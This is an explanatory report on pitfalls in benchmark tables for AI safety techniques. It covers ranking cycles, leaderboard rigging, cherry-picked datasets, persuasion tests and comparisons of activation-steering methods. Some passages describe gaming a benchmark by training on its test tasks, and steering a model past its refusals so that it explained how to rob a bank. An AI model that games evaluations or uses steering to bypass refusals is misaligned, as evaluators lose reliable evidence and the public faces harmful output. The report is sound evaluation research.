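| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 80.84% |

The accuracy metrics differ only in how strictly they match the wording of an answer, so they rank the models almost identically. In a majority ranking, two of them can override any third metric, and the result is then almost the same as ranking by accuracy alone.

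### What to do when no ranking is consistent

Gordienko and colleagues recommend first checking whether the rankings fit one of the patterns, such as single-peakedness, that rule out majority cycles. If they don't, an evaluator should compute the majority results anyway and report the order if it is consistent. If it isn't, the evaluator should check whether one entrant still beats every other. If none does, the evaluator should publish the shortlist described earlier and the conflicting results within it, so that users can choose by the metric they care about most.

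The researchers tried this on HELM's MMLU results, using accuracy, time and length as metrics. They also tried it on PMLB and OpenML, two collections of datasets for testing machine learning algorithms. The metrics for PMLB were accuracy and two kinds of robustness, and those for OpenML were accuracy, training time and prediction time.

| | HELM MMLU | PMLB | OpenML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits one of the patterns | 65% | 27% | 5% |
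| Consistent majority order | 81% | 81% | 50% |
| One entrant beats every other | 84% | 95% | 76% |

On OpenML, 40 of the 80 datasets gave a consistent order of the programs, although only four fitted a pattern. On another 21, one program beat all the others, but there was a conflict in the rest of the order. Of the remaining 19, 18 had a shortlist that excluded at least one program. So an evaluator who needs only a winner will often find one even when there is no full ranking.

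A consistent order can still depend on which questions happened to be chosen. For the HELM cases with a consistent order, the researchers repeatedly drew new sets of questions at random from the original ones and recalculated all three metrics. The original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of the draws on average, but the whole order stayed the same in only 75.6%.

### Tables that mix effectiveness with side effects

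None of these tables compares safety techniques, so applying their results to safety is an inference. A table with several measures of harmful output resembles the accuracy-only case and will probably give a consistent order, whether or not the winner is a good choice overall. A table with one measure of harmful output and two of side effects resembles the case with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, where about a fifth of the orders were inconsistent. In the invented example below, lower is better in every column.

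| | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | General ability lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 5% | 8% | 6 |
| Method B | 10% | 12% | 1 |
| Method C | 15% | 4% | 3 |

A beats B on both kinds of request, B beats C on harmful requests and general ability, and C beats A on both side effects. No method beats both of the others, so the shortlist contains all three.

An author could remove this cycle by adding two more harmful-request tests that rank the methods the same way as the existing one. A would then beat B 4 to 1, B would beat C 4 to 1, and A would beat C 3 to 2. The majority order would be A, B, C, the same as the order on harmful requests, and side effects would no longer influence it.

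Setting tolerances is a better way to choose. If a product must not answer more than 10% of harmful requests, C fails, and A beats B. If it must not refuse more than 10% of harmless ones, B fails, and C beats A.

### One ranking for users who disagree

Different groups of users can also want different things from the same models. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka et al., 2026) re-analysed about 89,000 LMArena votes on 52 models, fitting one Bradley-Terry ranking to all the votes and others to votes in single languages or language families. Grok 4 ranked in the top five overall but last on votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. The narrower rankings also separated the models much more sharply than the overall one.

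The paper's most striking figures are weaker evidence than they seem. It reports that about two thirds of decisive votes cancel out because another voter preferred the other model in the same pair. But if every voter had the same 60% chance of preferring one model to another, 80% of votes would cancel without any difference between groups. The paper also reports that five rankings together fit 96% of the votes to a standard that the single ranking meets for only 21%. A vote counts as fitted if any of the five agrees with it, so even two exactly opposite rankings could fit every decisive vote.

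The researchers also tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, and they kept groups with as few as 50 votes. A ranking of 52 models based on so few votes will partly reflect chance. Language probably affects which model people prefer, but testing each group's ranking on new votes would give a better estimate of how much.

### How much of a benchmark a developer must rig

A leaderboard also gives developers a reason to cheat. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it first. They assumed the model would then score perfectly on those tasks and as usual on the others. In voting theory, this is the same problem as bribing voters to move one candidate to the top of their ballots.

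The table shows the median across all the models on each benchmark. The leaderboard for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, had 4,507 models, and the MMLU results covered 22.

| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 28% | 54% |
| Median score | 40% | 50% |
| Pairwise majority | 51% | 50% |
| Mean win rate | 78% | 92% |

Under pairwise majority, coming first on half the tasks is always enough, because it guarantees at least a tie with every rival. The mean win rate demands more. Suppose the leader beats 95% of the other models on every task, and the developer's model normally beats half of them. If the developer trains on k of the 24 tasks, the model's average win rate is about

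(k + 0.5 × (24 − k)) / 24

This reaches 0.95 only when k is 21.6, so the developer has to train on 22 tasks. A few very large gains can raise the mean enough to make up for weak results elsewhere, but each task can add at most a full set of wins to the mean win rate.

The mean win rate is therefore the hardest of these rules to rig by training on the test, but also the easiest to disturb by adding entrants. Both are true because a model's score depends on every rival in every task. The study doesn't consider a developer who enters extra models to help a favourite, as technique 4 helped technique 2 in the nine-setting example. HELM's organisers used average scores instead of win rates for a newer benchmark in 2025, partly because win rates depend on who else enters, but this makes the benchmark easier to rig by training on its tasks.

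The medians also describe typical models, and nobody would try to push most of those to first place. For models already close to first place on BIG-Bench Hard, the mean win rate has no clear advantage. Training on five tasks or fewer would be enough to move 0.98% of the models to first place under the mean, 0.49% under the mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority, and the uncertainty ranges for the last two overlap.

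The assumptions make cheating look more effective than it may be, since real training on test questions may raise scores only partly and can lower them on other tasks. The equivalent for safety techniques would be to tune a filter on the prompts later used to test it. Researchers usually choose the entrants in their own papers and can see the prompts, so they could exploit either weakness. Testing on prompts they have never seen protects against that better than any ranking rule.

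### Choosing the settings after seeing the results

Authors can also make a technique look good by leaving settings out. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *The UCR Time Series Archive* with a method they designed to be useless. The archive, kept at the University of California, Riverside, contains sequences of measurements, such as heartbeats, that programs must sort into classes. A standard approach gives each new sequence the class of the most similar sequence whose class is already known. The useless method does the same after throwing away the first quarter of every sequence.

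On 20 datasets that the researchers selected, the useless method had a lower error rate than the standard one every time, by between 0.8 and 6.8 percentage points. These results are genuine, but on the full archive of 85 datasets the method lowered the error rate by at least one point on only 19, and on one it raised the rate by 23 points. If the datasets had been picked in advance, the sign test would put the probability of winning on all 20 by chance at about one in a million. The test isn't valid here because the researchers picked datasets on which the method won.

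Papers often report results for part of the archive without explaining the choice. Dau and colleagues cite one that used 22 datasets and another that used 48 of the 85, and point out that a reader can't tell whether the selection was fair. For several years, the archive's keepers gave access only to people who informally promised to test on every dataset, but some still reported a subset. It helps when a paper gives a reason, as one team did when it explained that it had used only 17 datasets with few examples because its method was slow.

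*A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (Komiyama and Maehara, 2018) shows that selecting datasets can even reverse a real difference. It compares two standard methods on 66 datasets: gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and logistic regression, which is simpler. Gradient boosting did better on average, but on the five datasets that most favoured logistic regression, logistic regression was significantly better (p = 0.0026).

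Reporting more settings gives no protection against a false claim if the author can choose them from a larger set. Suppose a technique has no average benefit, and its measured benefits in 30 settings vary at random around zero. The best ten will average roughly one standard deviation above zero, while a significant result needs only 0.52. If the author reports the best hundred of 300 settings, the average is about the same but the threshold falls to 0.16, so the false claim looks more convincing.

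Komiyama and Maehara propose that an inspector test the program again on datasets drawn at random from the same pool and compare the average with the published average. With five random datasets, the inspector detected the selection in their example in 959 of 1,000 trials. This takes far less work than repeating the whole comparison, but it requires a defined pool. For most safety techniques, someone would first have to list the models and types of prompt that the claim covers.

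Five settings chosen in advance can be better evidence than 20 chosen after seeing the scores. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) chose small sets of datasets from descriptions of the data, without looking at how any program had scored. In time-series classification, five of 112 datasets, chosen with the best selection method, ranked the programs almost as the full collection did, with a correlation of 0.95. For systems that recommend products or films, careful selection was hardly better than picking at random. A correlation of 0.95 over a whole ranking also doesn't guarantee the same winner.

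### Weak baselines and missing failures

A fair choice of settings doesn't help if the rival technique was poorly set up in all of them. Dau and colleagues suspect that many published improvements in their field have this flaw. Hundreds of papers report beating the archive's standard program, but smoothing the data first, or comparing each sequence with several neighbours instead of one, can often improve that program too. In many cases, simple changes like these would close most or all of the gap. If a new method includes one of them, its more complicated parts may get credit for an improvement that came from the simple change.

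Unequal tuning can make a new technique win most settings even when it is no better than the baseline. Suppose an author tries ten versions of the technique, reports the best score in each setting, and runs the baseline only once. If all ten versions and the baseline are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest of the eleven scores is equally likely to come from any of them, so the new technique will win about ten of every eleven settings. Steering methods are exposed to this problem because they require choosing where in the network to intervene and how strongly. A fair comparison gives each technique the same number of tries and chooses the best version of each using data that isn't in the final test.

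Whole studies can also go missing. Komiyama and Maehara point out that if an author tests a useless technique on N datasets at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant win is

1 − 0.95ᴺ

For 20 datasets, this is 64%. The same arithmetic applies if 20 teams each test the technique once. If only the successful teams publish, the public record will contain only wins. Readers could correct for this only if they knew how many teams had tried, which published tables don't show. Public registers of planned tests would help, because readers could at least see which registered tests had no published result.

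### Nine tests of persuasion

Even honest and complete tables can disagree if tests with the same name measure different things. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, October 2026) compared nine published tests of how persuasive a language model is. In one, the model tries to convince a simulated person to eat less meat. In another, it writes misleading evidence for a false claim, and in a third, it plays a con artist who asks for money. The researchers ran all nine on the same 15 models, with one language model playing the person to be persuaded and another acting as judge wherever a test needed them.

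Seven models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Excluding one test with unreliable scores, the average correlation between rankings on the other eight was 0.25, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Correcting for noise raises the average only to 0.29, so noise explains little of the disagreement. With 15 models the estimate is rough, and its 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.50.

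The tests agreed mostly because nearly all of them ranked the weaker models low. Among the ten models that the researchers ran on their own computers, the average correlation between tests was 0.35. Among the five most advanced models, which matter most to regulators, it was 0.00.

Refusals caused part of the disagreement. The researchers scored a refused attempt as zero, as if the model had tried and failed. When they left refusals out, the average correlation rose to 0.34. This adjustment misses models that avoid a task without openly refusing. In the false-claim test, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs instead of supporting it, so it scored low. When it did argue for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. A very persuasive model can therefore score low on this test because it usually declines to deceive.

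Training a model to refuse manipulative tasks lowers its persuasion score but may not reduce its ability to persuade, so a user who got around the refusals could still use that ability. If a table scores refusals as zero, readers can't tell this technique from one that removes the ability.

The tests also differ in the kind of persuasion they measure. Five involve mostly honest argument, and their rankings had an average correlation of 0.56. The rankings from the three reliable manipulation tests were almost uncorrelated, at 0.03. Eight tests are too few to establish this pattern firmly, but Dementaviciute and colleagues cite a separate study of six models on six manipulation tasks that found an average correlation of 0.055.

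These correlations compare models. The ranking of safety techniques on a single model might be more stable, but that needs checking. If a technique reduces manipulation on one of these tests, that alone gives little reason to expect it to do so on the others. Dementaviciute and colleagues advise regulators to ask which tasks a developer used, what the model had to do in them, and how the developer scored refusals.

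## Experiments comparing ways of steering a model

The persuasion tests in the previous section compared whole models, but researchers have also compared safety techniques directly. Steering is a useful example because many groups have proposed methods and some have tested them side by side. The method that appeared best depended on which others the researchers tested and which kinds of damage they measured.

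### Finding and using a concept direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, that it recalculates in every layer. To find the direction for a concept such as fear of marriage, researchers write some prompts that evoke the concept and others that don't. They run both sets through the model, record the activations for one token in each prompt, and look for a direction that separates the two groups.

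The simplest method, difference in means, subtracts one group's average from the other's. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with an average of (5, 2) for prompts that evoke the concept and (1, 2) for the rest. The difference is (4, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to a length of 1. To detect the concept, researchers measure how far a new activation lies along this direction. An activation of (4, 7) scores 4, which is closer to 5 than to 1, so the detector reports the concept. To steer, they add a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

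steered activation = activation + ε × direction

With ε = 2, the activation (1, 2) becomes (3, 2). A negative ε suppresses the concept.

Linear and logistic regression instead find a direction that predicts whether a prompt evokes the concept. Principal component analysis (PCA) pairs prompts from the two groups and finds the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most.

A direction that detects a concept well won't necessarily steer a model well. Beaglehole and colleagues illustrate this with two clouds of points, where one direction separates the clouds but moving one onto the other requires a shift in a different direction. In their experiments, a direction that detected whether text was English or Chinese also made a model translate. They note that a detector can tell the two languages apart by their characters alone, which gives no reason to expect this result, and they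 call the link between detection and steering an open question. Until someone explains the link, a method's wins at detection are weak evidence of how well it steers.

### The Recursive Feature Machine

Beaglehole and colleagues make one of the broadest claims for any steering method. Their paper first appeared in February 2025 as *Aggregate and conquer*, and *Science* published it a year later as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. Their method finds directions with a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), an algorithm that repeatedly learns to predict a concept and then works out which directions the prediction depended on.

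The predictor compares a new activation z with each training activation x. It measures their similarity as

K(z, x) = exp(−√((z − x)ᵀ M (z − x)) / L)

K is 1 when the two activations are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. L sets how quickly it falls, and the matrix M sets how much differences in each direction count. M initially weights all directions equally. The algorithm then repeats two steps.

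1. It fits a predictor, f(z) = α₁K(z, x₁) + … + αₙK(z, xₙ), choosing the weights α so that f is close to 1 for prompts that evoke the concept and close to 0 for the others. A penalty on large weights limits how closely the predictor can follow noise.
2. At each training activation, it calculates the gradient ∇f, the direction in which the prediction rises fastest. It then replaces M with the average of ∇f∇fᵀ over all the training activations.

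The second step makes the next predictor more sensitive to directions that mattered in the last one. Suppose a concept is present when the first of two numbers is either very high or very low. The gradients might be (3, 0) at half the points and (−3, 0) at the other half. Their average is zero, which would not show that the first number matters. Multiplying each gradient by its own transpose before averaging removes the sign, so M has 9 in the top left corner and 0 elsewhere. The next predictor then responds only to differences in the first number.

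After eight rounds in each layer, the researchers take the leading eigenvectors of M, the directions with the most influence on the prediction, as the concept's directions. For detection, they score an activation along these directions in every layer and train a final predictor on all the scores. With two directions from each of the 32 layers of the open model Llama-3.1-8B, the predictor receives 64 numbers. For steering, they keep only the top direction in each layer and add a multiple of it to the activation, so an RFM steers with the same straight shift as the simpler methods even though it can learn a more complicated pattern.

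### The case for generality

In the first preprint, the researchers tested detection on seven benchmarks for hallucinated, harmful, toxic or untruthful text, using two Llama models and one of Google's Gemma models. For steering, they pushed models towards other human languages, JavaScript, poetry, harmful answers and invented facts. They could also steer with a sum of two directions, such as dishonesty and Shakespearean English, although earlier researchers had tried combining directions without success. They also trained an RFM on product reviews rated from 1 to 5, so that changing ε moved the model's own reviews gradually from hostile to enthusiastic. Difference in means and PCA need two groups of examples and can't learn from ratings in this way.

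The published version covers many more concepts. According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, the researchers looked for 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, experts, famous people and fondness for particular places. They worked with vision-language models as well as text models. When they strengthened the "conspiracy theorist" direction in a large vision-language model and asked about the "Blue Marble" photograph of Earth, the model answered as a conspiracy theorist would.

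This range is the strongest part of the case for the method. The same procedure works for a mood, a programming language and a refusal, and it needs little data. The preprint used as few as 64 labelled prompts for a concept, and the conspiracy example in the later work used 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 others. The researchers also published their code. These results support the claim that many concepts have usable directions in several models. The evidence on whether an RFM finds better directions than simpler methods is more mixed.

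In the preprint's main numerical test of steering, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B translated Python programs into JavaScript while the researchers steered them with directions from five methods. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rated the translations from 1 to 5. RFM directions did best overall, and PCA produced no valid translations. The researchers also ran 15 of the top-rated programs, and 14 worked. For translation between human languages, however, all five methods received similar ratings. These tests did not compare steering with simply asking the model to write JavaScript, so the results compare ways of finding a direction but don't show whether steering was worth doing.

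### Reading the detection table

The preprint's table for hallucination detection on Llama-3.1-8B compares eight variants of the detector. Five combine scores from all the layers, and three use only the best layer. Four of the eight include an RFM in the individual layers, the final predictor or both. On every dataset, the most accurate variant is one of those four.

| Dataset | Best variant with an RFM | Best variant without one | Lead |
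|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 93.8 ± 0.2 (RFM in both stages) | 93.5 ± 0.2 (logistic regression in both stages) | 0.3 |
| HaluEval, general | 84.6 ± 0.5 (RFM, then linear regression) | 84.0 ± 0.4 (linear regression in both stages) | 0.6 |
| FAVA | 68.4 ± 4.0 (RFM, then either one) | 66.1 ± 3.8 (linear regression in both stages) | 2.3 |
| HaluEval-Wild | 70.2 ± 5.3 (RFM in the best layer) | 68.6 ± 5.7 (linear regression in the best layer) | 1.6 |

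The winning variant changes from dataset to dataset. The variant with an RFM in both stages wins on HaluEval, but it scores 64.5 on HaluEval-Wild, below all three single-layer variants. The single-layer RFM wins on HaluEval-Wild but comes last of the eight on HaluEval. A developer has to install one variant, and two RFM variants share the best average over the four datasets, 77.6. The best average without an RFM is 76.7, from linear regression in both stages, so choosing an RFM in advance gains about one point.

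If all eight variants were equally good and the datasets were independent, an RFM variant would win on all four datasets with probability (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. But the datasets aren't fully independent, because both HaluEval rows use directions learned from the same training questions.

The preprint's other detection table covers harmful, toxic and untruthful text, with three datasets and three models. It reports F1 scores, which combine the share of real cases that a detector finds with the share of flagged cases that are real. RFM variants win in seven of the nine columns, and linear regression in both stages wins the other two, both on the ToxicChat dataset. Including the hallucination results, RFM variants win in 11 of 13 columns. If the columns were independent, a result at least that good would happen by chance about 1% of the time. But the 13 columns come from seven datasets. If each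 dataset is counted once, with the majority of models deciding the winner, RFM variants win six of seven, and the probability of doing at least that well by chance is again about 6%. This is modest evidence that an RFM helps.

The paper's wording makes the pattern seem stronger. It attributes the best results on these datasets to "aggregation and/or RFM" (aggregation means combining the layers). Six of the eight variants fit that description, so a randomly chosen winner would fit it 75% of the time. On the hallucination datasets with Gemma-2-9B, the winner fitted it in three of four cases, the share expected by chance.

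### What the ± means

The figures after the ± signs show how much the scores varied when the researchers divided the data at random in different ways. The preprint explicitly calls them standard deviations only for TruthGen, a dataset of true and false statements, but it describes similar random divisions for most of the other datasets. A standard deviation of this kind describes the uncertainty of a score from a single test on one division, not the uncertainty of the average, which should be smaller, or of the difference between two methods.

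On HaluEval-Wild, each of the 20 divisions had a test set of only 50 questions, so the RFM's lead of 1.6 points amounts to less than one question per test. The methods appear to have used the same divisions, so the researchers could make a paired comparison by subtracting one method's score from the other's on each division and reporting how much the differences varied. The tables give only each method's own variation, so the strength of the lead is uncertain. The differences would have a standard deviation of about 7.8 points if the two methods' scores varied independently across divisions, but about 2.5 points if the scores had a correlation of 0.9 because hard test sets were hard for both methods.

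If the 20 divisions were treated as separate samples, the average lead would be 0.9 standard errors in the independent case and 2.9 in the correlated case. Even 2.9 would be too high, because the divisions share many questions.

The ±0.2 ranges for HaluEval don't show how the scores would change with different training examples. The researchers kept the training set fixed and changed only which of the remaining questions they used for tuning and testing. The lead of 0.3 points is about six questions in a test of 2,000.

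Some of the entries may also be wrong. On HaluEval-Wild, two pairs of variants have identical averages and standard deviations for both accuracy and F1. GPT-4o, which the researchers asked to judge the same texts, has identical figures on both HaluEval datasets. These look like copying errors. They don't affect any winner in the table above, but they are a reason not to read much into small gaps.

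### Tuning and the choice of rivals

The researchers tuned some methods more than others. For each RFM, they tried 30 combinations of settings (six values of L and five penalties) and chose the best on validation data. They tried 11 settings for linear regression and used the software's defaults for logistic regression. They also kept different numbers of directions per layer for different datasets, from one on ToxicChat to six on HaluEval-Wild. Choosing settings on validation data is legitimate, but a tuned logistic regression might have closed the 0.3-point gap on HaluEval.

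The comparison with GPT-4o has a similar problem. On HaluEval, the best detector scored 93.8 and GPT-4o scored 65.2, but the detector had been trained on thousands of labelled examples from the same dataset, while GPT-4o had only a prompt. The ToxicChat comparison also included a specialised toxicity classifier trained on that dataset, which scored 0.772, slightly above the best activation-based detector at 0.754 and well above GPT-4o at 0.544. Labelled training data probably accounts for much of the detectors' lead over GPT-4o, so that lead is weaker evidence that a small model's activations contain information that a larger model misses when it reads the text.

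### Half of the concepts, or nearly all

A steering result can depend heavily on which token supplies the activations, even when the method stays the same. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), one of whom worked on the original study, tested different tokens on the same 512 concepts in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*. Every prompt to Llama-3.1-8B ends with the same four tokens, which introduce the model's reply: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The original study always used the closing marker. The table shows the percentage of concepts that RFM directions steered successfully.

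| Class | Closing marker (original) | Opening marker | "Assistant" | Line break | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3 | 74.5 | 9.3 | 12.1 | 72.7 |
| Places | 20.0 | 76.7 | 6.7 | 23.3 | 77.9 |
| Famous people | 62.5 | 46.4 | 24.7 | 33.4 | 62.7 |
| Experts | 54.7 | 36.3 | 13.5 | 33.9 | 78.6 |
| Moods | 99.0 | 72.5 | 78.8 | 96.9 | 99.0 |
| Average | 49.3 | 61.3 | 26.6 | 39.9 | 78.2 |

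With the original choice of token, the method steered almost every mood but only about one fear in ten. Switching to the opening marker raised the share of fears steered to 74.5% but lowered the share of moods to 72.5%. No fixed token was best for every class.

Choosing one of four tokens in each of 32 layers allows 4³² combinations, too many to test. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead chose tokens using attention, the mechanism that controls how much each token draws on earlier ones. The prompts that evoke a concept start with an instruction, such as to speak as someone who is afraid of marriage. In each layer, the researchers chose the token with the most attention to that instruction, which raised the average to 78.2%. They also changed the labels on these prompts from 1 to the amount of attention, because an instruction to fear snakes changes the answer to "What is your greatest fear?"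 far more than the answer to "What color is the sky?" With both changes, RFM directions steered about 95% of the concepts.

This supports the claim that models contain steerable directions for many concepts, but it makes older comparisons of steering methods harder to interpret. Changing only the token raised the average from 26.6% to 61.3%. A method could therefore lose a comparison because it used a poor token, and one that failed on fears in one paper might succeed on them in another. Davarmanesh and colleagues found that better tokens also improved results with other ways of finding directions. RFM still gave the best overall results in their tests, but the two papers share an author, so this isn't independent confirmation.

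The 512 concepts also come from only five classes of roughly 100 each, and success depended heavily on the class. Someone who wants to steer honesty or caution can't rely on the average rate to predict success, because neither concept belongs to any of the five classes.

### Adding prompting to the comparison

A model will often express a concept if someone asks it to, so prompting is the obvious alternative to steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting, fine-tuning (further training of the model) and several activation methods on the same tests, using 500 concepts and two Gemma-2 models with two and nine billion parameters. Prompting beat all the existing steering methods, and fine-tuning came next. Simple baselines also outperformed sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that breaks activations into many separate features, some of which researchers can use for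 steering.

*AxBench* scores each answer from 0 to 2 on three points: how clearly it expresses the concept (C), whether it addresses the user's instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). It combines them with the harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer that scores 0 for concept, relevance or fluency gets 0 overall, so a method can't win by repeating the concept's name in gibberish. But a partial loss of relevance lowers the overall score much less than a missing concept does. A fluent answer that expresses the concept clearly but barely addresses the question gets 2 for fluency, 2 for concept and 1 for relevance, which gives 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2), or 1.5. The formula doesn't measure damage outside the answer, such as a loss of mathematical ability or a weaker tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

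### When one safety behaviour changes another

*SteeringControl* (2025), a benchmark later renamed SteeringSafety, measures how effectively a method steers behaviours such as refusal, hallucination and bias in three models. It also measures how much steering one behaviour changes the others, a side effect that matters especially for safety.

Geometry shows why such spillover is likely. Suppose the direction for refusal is (1, 0) and the direction for bias is (0.6, 0.8), each with a length of 1. Adding 2 units of refusal shifts the activation by (2, 0), which also moves it 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 units along the bias direction. If the two directions were at right angles, the shift along the bias direction would be zero in that layer. Even then, later layers could mix the two, so researchers have to test the model's behaviour rather than rely on the angle.

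A method can therefore win separate tests on refusal, hallucination and bias without being able to improve all three in one model. In the same way, a technique can be effective in most settings and free of side effects in most settings, but rarely both at once.

### Efficacy against side effects

Yang, Jiang and colleagues released SteerScope, the widest comparison so far, in October 2026 (*Does Steering Break Your Model?*). It tests 19 activation methods and four baselines (two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning), again on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the stronger kind of prompting, which the paper calls Prompt Steering, a language model turns the concept into a short piece of context that goes before the user's instruction.

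For each of 500 concepts, the researchers used another language model to write 72 pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without. They trained all the methods on this data, but limited full fine-tuning to 20 concepts because it required so much compute. GPT-4o-mini then rated how clearly the steered model's answers expressed each concept, from 0 to 2.

Eleven further measures track side effects. They cover relevance, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, exact instruction-following, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones. Each loss, d, is a share of the measure's full range, so a fall of 0.2 on a 0-to-2 scale counts as 0.1. The composite is their plain average:

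side effects = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁) / 11

Most steering methods have an adjustable strength, ε in the earlier formula. Many comparisons use one strength for each method, as another benchmark, FaithSteer-BENCH, does. Yang and colleagues instead tested a range of strengths and plotted how side effects grew as the model expressed the concept more strongly. This keeps one method from seeming safer only because the researchers applied it more weakly.

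Stronger steering generally expressed the concept more and caused more side effects. A-PSR, an activation method that learns both a direction and how strongly to apply it at each token, had some of the strongest effects. At the strength that gave its best score on AxBench's formula, it raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. A-PSR beat Prompt Steering on AxBench's overall score, but no activation method expressed the concept more than Prompt Steering on either model without also causing more side effects.

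Prompting still isn't better for every purpose. A-PSR reaches levels of expression that Prompt Steering doesn't, and some users might accept the damage. Individual activation methods also did better than prompting on particular abilities. Weak steering sometimes slightly improved other behaviour, and steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed the improvement. Yang and colleagues suggest that the concepts overlap inside the model, so a small push towards one can help or harm another.

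Methods that learn from training usually had fewer side effects for the same steering effect than methods that calculate a direction, such as difference in means, but they could need more data. With only a few examples, difference in means kept a fairly large share of its full effect, while A-PSR needed many more examples to get close to its full effect. The ranking may therefore differ from the main results for a developer who has only a dozen examples of a new kind of misuse.

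The composite depends on how its 11 measures are weighted. With equal weights, a method that increased answers to harmful requests by 55 percentage points and changed nothing else would have a composite of 5 points (55/11), the same as a method that lost 5 points on every measure. The first would be far worse for a public chatbot. Improvements on one measure also offset losses on another. The finding about Prompt Steering holds under the equal weights that Yang and colleagues chose as their default, and the rankings on individual side effects differ, especially on the smaller model.

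### How the conclusion changed

The comparisons reached different conclusions because they asked progressively harder questions.

| Comparison | Rivals | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaglehole and colleagues, program translation | Five ways of finding a direction | Quality of the translation | RFM best |
| *AxBench* | Activation methods, fine-tuning and prompting | Concept, relevance and fluency | Prompting best |
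| Yang and colleagues, with AxBench's score | Newer activation methods included | Concept, relevance and fluency | A-PSR beats Prompt Steering |
| Yang and colleagues, full test | The same methods | Concept expression and eleven side effects | No activation method expresses the concept more without more side effects |

All four results can be true. An RFM may find the best directions even if prompting is a better way to get JavaScript. A-PSR may be the best choice for someone who cares only about AxBench's three criteria. The harder comparisons matter more to a developer, because a developer can prompt the model instead and has to deal with every side effect.

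Prompting is a weaker alternative to steering when the model resists the instruction. Beaglehole and colleagues steered models to stop refusing, and one then explained how to rob a bank. Someone searching for vulnerabilities could learn from this what the model would say if its refusals failed, which an ordinary request wouldn't show. But AxBench and SteerScope mostly measure whether a model can bring a topic or style into its answers, using concepts that researchers sampled from a list of features found by sparse autoencoders. A developer usually wants to suppress a behaviour, possibly against a user who is trying to bring it out, and neither benchmark's main score measures that.

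Neither AxBench nor SteerScope tests RFM directions. AxBench appeared shortly before the method's first preprint, and the method isn't among the 23 in SteerScope. Yang and colleagues list CLAS, a later steering method by three of RFM's developers, in a longer catalogue, but they didn't test it. No independent comparison appears to include the method from the *Science* paper, so the evidence that it outperforms other activation methods still comes from its own developers' tests. How it compares with prompting is unknown. The results for other activation methods give some reason to expect side effects, since it also adds a direction to the activations.

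### Steering in other languages

SteerScope also tests whether methods that learned from prompts in one language still work in others. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on English prompts, then used the same strength in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Retention is the improvement in AxBench's overall score in the four new languages, divided by the improvement in English. The table shows some results for Gemma-2-2B, with gains and losses in points on the 0-to-2 scales, compared with the unsteered model in the same language.

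| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Steering | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 57% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |
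| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 43% |

With difference in means, the answers expressed the concepts just as strongly in the other languages, but they lost more than twice as much relevance, and their loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58. A test that measured only how strongly the concepts were expressed would have shown perfect transfer. With FLAS, which uses a trained network to move activations in several small steps, the effect on the concept fell by more than half, and the loss of relevance shrank slightly.

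Of the 13 methods in the full table, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages than in English, and nine lost more fluency. Some of these differences are tiny: the 11 include full fine-tuning, whose loss of relevance was 0.685 in English and 0.686 in the other languages. The table leaves out methods that improved the English score by less than 0.1 points, because the ratio would be unstable, so it covers only methods that worked in English.

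Retention could slightly understate how well the adjustable methods transfer. Yang and colleagues chose each strength on the same English prompts that they used to score it. They acknowledge that this may inflate the English scores, which would lower the ratio. Prompt Steering is unaffected because it has no strength to adjust. This inflation is unlikely to explain a retention of 46%.

### Two small models from one family

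AxBench and SteerScope used the same two Gemma 2 models, drew concepts from the same source and had language models judge the answers, so their agreement about prompting is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated studies. The result held for both sizes of Gemma 2, so it doesn't depend on one particular model, but it may still be due to how Google trained this family. Testing a single family can't show how much results vary between families.

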